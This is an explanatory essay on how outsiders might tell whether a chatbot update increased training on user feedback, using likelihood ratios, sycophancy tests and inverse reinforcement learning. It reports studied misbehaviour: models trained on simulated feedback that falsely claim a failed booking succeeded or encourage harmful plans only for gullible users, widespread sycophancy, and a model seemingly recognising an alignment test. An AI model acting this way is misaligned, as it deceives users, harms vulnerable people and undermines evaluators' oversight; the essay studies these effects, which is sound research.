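The experiment does not completely rule out human approval as a cause. All five models had already been trained as assistants, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters at an earlier stage may have taught models to prefer warmth to correctness. Fine-tuning on warm replies could then amplify that preference. They also caution that commercial training is more sophisticated than theirs, and that real users may rarely combine an emotional disclosure with a factual question.

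Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's April rollback as a case of the same trade-off in a deployed product, and describe it as the reversal of a "personality" update. In its longer account, OpenAI put more emphasis on user feedback. Both descriptions could be true, and both fit what users saw that weekend.

Training for warmth is an especially hard rival explanation to rule out because a user-feedback reward would probably make a chatbot warmer too, as rewarding heart reactions did at Meta. If a new version is both warmer and more sycophantic, either kind of training could explain it.

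### From a rise in sycophancy to a probability

When several causes can produce the same rise, a tester can at most say how probable each has become. Suppose, with invented figures, that before looking at any scores a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer has strengthened its user-feedback reward. If it has, the tester expects to see a rise in sycophancy with probability 0.6. If it hasn't, noise, product changes and other training changes could still produce a rise, with a combined probability of 0.3. After seeing a rise, the probability that the developer strengthened the reward is

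(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%

The tester should consider the idea more likely than before, but still slightly more likely to be false than true. How far the probability moves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the rival explanation. Here it is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.3, the assumed share of updates with no change to user-feedback training in which sycophancy still rises. Outsiders know less about this figure than about the others. If the share were one half, the same observation would raise the tester's probability that user-feedback training had changed only from 30% to 34%, whereas a share of one in ten would raise it to 72%. Far too few updates have disclosed causes to estimate the share reliably, and companies choose which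 ones to explain.

Careful measurement improves the ratio only modestly. Suppose that noise and product changes account for 0.1 of the probability of a rise under both explanations. Ruling them out leaves 0.5 and 0.2, which increases the ratio from 2 to 2.5 and the probability of a user-feedback reward from 46% to 52%. Most of the remaining doubt is about other changes in training, which better error bars and parallel tests can't rule out.

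Running more sycophancy tests helps only if they could have given different results. Two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 4, which would bring the probability of a user-feedback reward to 63%. But warmth training would probably raise scores on both ELEPHANT and Spiral-Bench, much as a user-feedback reward would. If the two scores nearly always rise together whatever the cause, the second rise adds almost no evidence.

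### Why a fall is weaker evidence than a rise

The same calculation usually changes the estimate less when sycophancy falls. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has weakened its user-feedback reward. If it has, sycophancy falls with probability 0.8. But developers now train against sycophancy, so it might fall with probability 0.6 even if the weight on user feedback stays the same. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, so observing a fall raises the probability from 30% to only 36%.

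The disclosed cases support this asymmetry. OpenAI attributed GPT-5's lower sycophancy to a reward against sycophancy, and the October improvement to training on distress. It didn't mention reducing the weight on user feedback in either case. As far as outsiders know, anyone who inferred such a reduction from the falling scores would have been wrong both times.

Companies have less reason to raise sycophancy on purpose than to lower it, so a rise is more likely than a fall to be a side effect of pursuing something else, such as users' approval or a warmer personality. A rise therefore deserves more attention, but since either goal could have caused it, it doesn't establish that training on user feedback changed.

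Screening before launch changes both calculations, because a company that blocks sycophantic models will release fewer of them whatever it rewards. Suppose screening lowers the probability of a visible rise to 0.3 with a stronger user-feedback reward and 0.1 without one. A rise is then rarer, but three times as likely with the stronger reward as without it, so seeing one would raise the tester's probability of a stronger reward from 30% to 56%. Seeing no rise becomes less reassuring. It lowers that probability only to 25%, compared with 20% under the original figures, because the company may have strengthened the reward and then trained away the sycophancy that its own tests could detect.

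## Evidence that would point more specifically to user feedback

Testers could look for behaviours that training on user feedback encourages and other kinds of training mostly don't, instead of running more sycophancy tests. These behaviours needn't involve agreeing with anyone. One example is the farewells of Meta's chatbots that were trained on users' heart reactions.

### Why a pattern can tell more than a score

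In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven dimensions of alignment. Self-interest and acceptance of oversight shifted most clearly, but the overall score did not change.

A pattern of changes can also distinguish between causes that a single score can't. Fine-tuning on warm replies and rewarding hearts would both make a chatbot warmer and probably more agreeable, but only the reward would be likely to make it end conversations early. In the earlier invented example, a rise in sycophancy raised the probability of a stronger user-feedback reward from 30% to 46%. Suppose the tester also finds a new habit of saying goodbye, which would appear with probability 0.3 if the developer had strengthened the reward and 0.03 if it hadn't. If the two observations are independent given the cause, the probability rises to 90%. If the tester looks for the habit and doesn't find it, the probability falls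 only to 38%, because most user-feedback rewards wouldn't produce that habit.

Almost everything here depends on the figure of 0.03, which I made up for the example and nobody has measured.

### Habits that attract clicks

In Meta AI's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Han and colleagues show that chatbots trained on hearts said goodbye when it didn't fit the conversation, though the length of their answers barely changed. One answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice to chat, and the most strongly trained one said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

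Training on thumbs-up clicks should have different effects. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then click it on the concrete answer that follows. Their predictor of thumbs-up clicks therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. A chatbot trained directly on such a predictor should ask fewer of these questions and write longer answers. So an outsider needs to know which buttons a product has, and when people press them, before deciding what to look for.

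Other changes could produce the same habits. Many changes to training alter the length of answers, and a developer who wants more direct answers might discourage clarifying questions without using clicks. Habits can even grow during reinforcement learning when nothing rewards them. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so it couldn't favour them, yet the average answer went from 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. A chatbot might pick up farewells in the same way.

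A company is most likely to remove a chatbot's most visible habits before release. Meta tracks features such as emojis, length and stock phrases through each stage of training. When emoji use spiked in two versions of its social chatbots, the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it.

None of the outside comparisons between commercial versions counted farewells, though anyone who has saved the replies could do so in minutes.

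Some habits please users only because users can't see what happened. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

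A tester could give two versions of a chatbot the same broken tool and count how often each admits the failure. A rise in false claims of success would not by itself point to user feedback, because any scorer who can't see the tool, including a paid rater, might reward those claims. The outside comparisons of chatbot versions didn't include this test.

### Users who are easier to please

A user-feedback reward could also teach a chatbot to treat people differently. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues simulated users of a therapy chatbot who wanted to do something harmful. Some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging them, while others were independent and did not. Even when the gullible group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Models trained in these experiments often scored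 no higher than before on standard sycophancy tests.

An overall average can miss a change that affects only a small group of users. Suppose a chatbot starts to encourage 80% of gullible users but still encourages only 1% of other users. If gullible users make up 2% of the test, the overall rate rises from 1% to about 2.6%, which a test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss. Giving the chatbot the same requests from gullible and independent users would reveal a gap of 79 percentage points.

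A gap between the two kinds of user in a single version is weak evidence, because chatbots adapt to their users anyway. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, with no further training. Testers should therefore check whether the gap grew from one version to the next, although training for personalisation could also widen it. Training on distress should narrow it, because that training is meant to make a chatbot more careful with vulnerable people, but this could hide the effect of user feedback.

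Williams and colleagues designed their users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often models learn this from real clicks. The human comparisons examined in *From Preference Data to Personalization* give some support, because people preferred validating answers more strongly when the user had not seemed open to disagreement. The study's 3,298 test prompts vary whether the user seems open to disagreement, so a tester could run them on successive versions of a chatbot and check whether agreement grew most with users who resist correction. The study compared kinds of context but did not test successive versions.

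### Agreement where users reward it

Ordinary users and paid raters favour agreement in different contexts, which suggests another pattern to look for. The table gives the margin, in percentage points, by which people preferred the more agreeable answer in each of the three datasets from the same study.

| Type of conversation | Chatbot Arena (users) | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Community Alignment (annotators) |
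|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | 14.2 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 23.4 | 3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | 7.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| High stakes | 16.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Arena users and crowdworkers rewarded agreement with valid facts to a similar degree. When the user made an invalid moral claim or the stakes were high, Arena users rewarded agreement far more than crowdworkers did. If a new version of a chatbot agreed more in just those cases, the change would look more like the result of training on users' votes than on crowdworkers' ratings.

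This pattern is a hypothesis, and no outside comparison of commercial versions has tested for it. The datasets differ in their questions and answers as well as their raters, and some of the figures may come from little more than 100 comparisons. With samples that small, the 20-point difference on moral claims would be only about two standard errors. Warmth training could also raise agreement most in personal conversations.

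### Inferring a reward from conversations

A researcher can infer from many conversations a reward that would explain them, without choosing in advance which signs to look for. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the inferred reward is called an effective reward.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. People donated the Character.AI and Replika conversations. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 participants talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot that had a minimal system prompt and remembered earlier sessions.

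First, a language model labelled every message. A user's message could show distress with an external cause, internal distress, a request for help, a significant belief, or no vulnerability. A reply could do one of seven things:

- set a boundary, push back or refer the user elsewhere
- express care
- give advice
- ask a follow-up question
- validate feelings
- agree with a belief
- do something else

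The labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but the model detected only about a third of the boundaries, pushback and referrals they identified.

Next, the researchers counted how often each combination of message and reply led to each kind of next message. They then looked for a reward R(s,a) for every reply a to every kind of message s, which makes 35 numbers for each chatbot. The total value of a reply is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what tends to follow:

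Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + 0.95 · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the user's next message, E is the average over possible next messages, and V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over the seven replies. The method assumes that the chatbot gives each reply with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a))

It adjusts the 35 rewards until these probabilities match the conversations as closely as possible, with a small penalty for large rewards.

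For example, suppose a chatbot responds to a distressed user with a question 40% of the time and with advice 20% of the time. The question's total value must be higher than the advice's by ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.69. If both replies tend to lead to the same next messages, the question's immediate reward must be higher by the same amount. If advice tends to lead to more valuable messages than the question does, its immediate reward must be more than 0.69 lower.

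The results differed a good deal between chatbots. When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give advice, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI. Replika mostly asked questions. These differences may partly reflect who the users were and how the researchers obtained the conversations.

For most purposes, the method predicted replies about as well as counting how often each reply followed each kind of message, though it did better where there were few examples. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply was right 5 to 18 points more often, so much of what shapes a reply is missing from the user's latest message.

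### The four-week drift

Over the four weeks, the estimated probability that GPT-4.1 asked a follow-up question fell by 8.3 points a week when users expressed internal distress, and by 6.5 points a week when the distress had an external cause. When the distress was internal, the probability that it set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by 3.7 points a week. Across all conversations, most of the increase in such replies came from boundaries and referrals, and only 8% came from challenging what the user had said.

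A change in the mix of messages users sent can't explain the decline in follow-up questions. Chu and colleagues found no detectable change in the mix of the five kinds of message. When they recalculated each week's replies using the first week's mix, follow-up questions still fell by 6.3 points overall, compared with 6.2 points in the original data. However, users may have disclosed more serious problems within the same category by the fourth week. A simpler analysis of the raw counts confirmed the decline for external distress, but the decline for internal distress was no longer significant.

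This drift is a reason for caution in treating fewer questions as a sign of user feedback. Meta's heart-trained chatbots also asked fewer follow-up questions, although those were mostly closing questions such as "How can I help you further?" GPT-4.1 could have asked fewer questions because its memory of each participant grew, without any retraining. Chu and colleagues don't identify the exact snapshot of GPT-4.1, so an unannounced update is also possible. Starting participants in different calendar weeks would help separate these explanations, because an update would affect everyone on the same date, while the effect of memory would depend on how long each person had taken part.

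The study is also the closest look so far at whether a commercial chatbot treats some users differently. When distress had an external cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask a follow-up question if the user had high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. The researchers call this result exploratory, and the two groups wrote their own messages, which may have differed. The study doesn't compare versions of the model, so it can't show whether training widened the gap.

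### Why the effective reward isn't the training reward

Chu and colleagues state that the method "cannot recover a platform's training objective from transcripts". The transcripts reflect the whole product, including its system prompt and safety filters. An instruction to ask fewer questions would lower the effective reward for questions, just as retraining might. Training can also change behaviour without any reward, as it did when researchers fine-tuned models on warm replies.

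Even if a training reward were the only influence, many different rewards would fit the conversations equally well. To see this, choose any number f(s) for each kind of message and change the rewards to

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + f(s) − 0.95 · E[f(s′)]

The total value of every reply to message s then rises by the same amount, f(s), so the probabilities don't change. The method selects one set of rewards by favoring small values, but a developer's actual rewards may not be the smallest that fit.

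The categories also lose information. A frank reply and a flattering one both count as advice if advice is their main purpose, though a reward based on user feedback might be very different for each.

Applying the method to two versions of a chatbot that answered the same messages would remove the influences they share, but it would still combine the effects of everything the developer changed between them.

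### A calibration study

Researchers could test how well any of these signs work on models whose training they know. No published study has done all of this, so what follows is a proposal. Kaplan comes closest, with null tests and known amounts of training, but he trained on harmful advice rather than user feedback, and nobody had to guess the cause from the results. Han and colleagues used known amounts of user-feedback reward but reported no sycophancy tests.

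The study would start from several open models that had finished supervised fine-tuning. Researchers would train some copies with user-feedback rewards of different weights, using real reactions if a company would share them. Other copies would get a rival change:

- fine-tuning on warm replies
- a weaker primary reward
- an AI judge that rewards supportiveness
- training on how to respond to distress
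- a repeat of the old recipe with a different random seed

Some copies should be trained with both a stronger user-feedback reward and a penalty for sycophancy, since companies may well use both. Each recipe needs several training runs, because one run can't show how much of a result is due to chance.

A separate team would run the same tests on every copy, covering sycophancy, delusion validation, farewells, questions, answer length and matched pairs of users. Analysts would then see the results for each pair of old and new models, without knowing how the models were trained, and estimate the probability of each possible cause. They could practise on some model families, but the researchers should score them on others, because the analysts might otherwise learn the quirks of one model.

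Suppose the analysts judge 60 pairs. They blame user feedback in 14 of the 20 pairs where researchers had strengthened it (70%) and in 8 of the 40 where they hadn't (20%). A verdict of "user feedback" would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and would raise a 30% starting probability to 60%. The 20% false-alarm rate would still be uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 35%, but outsiders currently have to guess this rate.

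Cost would limit the size of the models. Han and colleagues used 256 high-end graphics processors for one to two days to train one 70-billion-parameter chatbot, so sixty such runs would take roughly 370,000 to 740,000 processor-hours. Smaller models would be far cheaper to train, but analysts who did well on them might do worse on a commercial chatbot, especially if its developer had removed the obvious signs.

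### Which disclosures would help most

A developer could settle much of this by disclosing a few facts, most usefully test results from a model trained on the same recipe without the user-feedback reward. These would show how much the reward changed the finished model, which comparisons between releases cannot isolate. Ideally, the developer would also test the old recipe with only that reward added, since the reward's effect can differ between recipes.

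The next piece of evidence would be whether the weight on user feedback had risen or fallen. A developer could disclose this in one sentence, and it would show directly whether the reward changed, though not whether the change caused the sycophancy. The developer should also give the weights on the other rewards and the scales of all the scores, because a weight of 0.1 on a score from 0 to 10 can matter as much as a weight of 1 on a score from 0 to 1.

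It would help less if the developer said only whether user feedback was a reward. A developer that said no could still have used clicks to choose fine-tuning examples or releases, and a yes wouldn't show whether anything had changed. Suppose a tester puts the probability of a stronger user-feedback reward at 46%, and thinks that half of the remaining cases involve an unchanged user-feedback reward. A yes would raise the probability of a stronger reward to 63%.

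Access to adjacent checkpoints would help least in identifying the cause, because it mainly rules out noise and product changes. In the earlier example, ruling these out raised the probability only from 46% to 52%. But unlike the other disclosures, access would let outsiders check the results without trusting the company's account. They could also run newly devised tests on the checkpoints later.

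### Use by regulators, courts and auditors

None of the researchers who compared chatbot versions reports that a regulator, court or auditor has relied on such a comparison as evidence about training. They were studying chatbots, not legal proceedings, so this doesn't prove that none has. Auditors may sometimes be wary of behavioural evidence. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

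If an official has the power to demand training records, a version comparison only has to show which update to ask about, not prove what changed.
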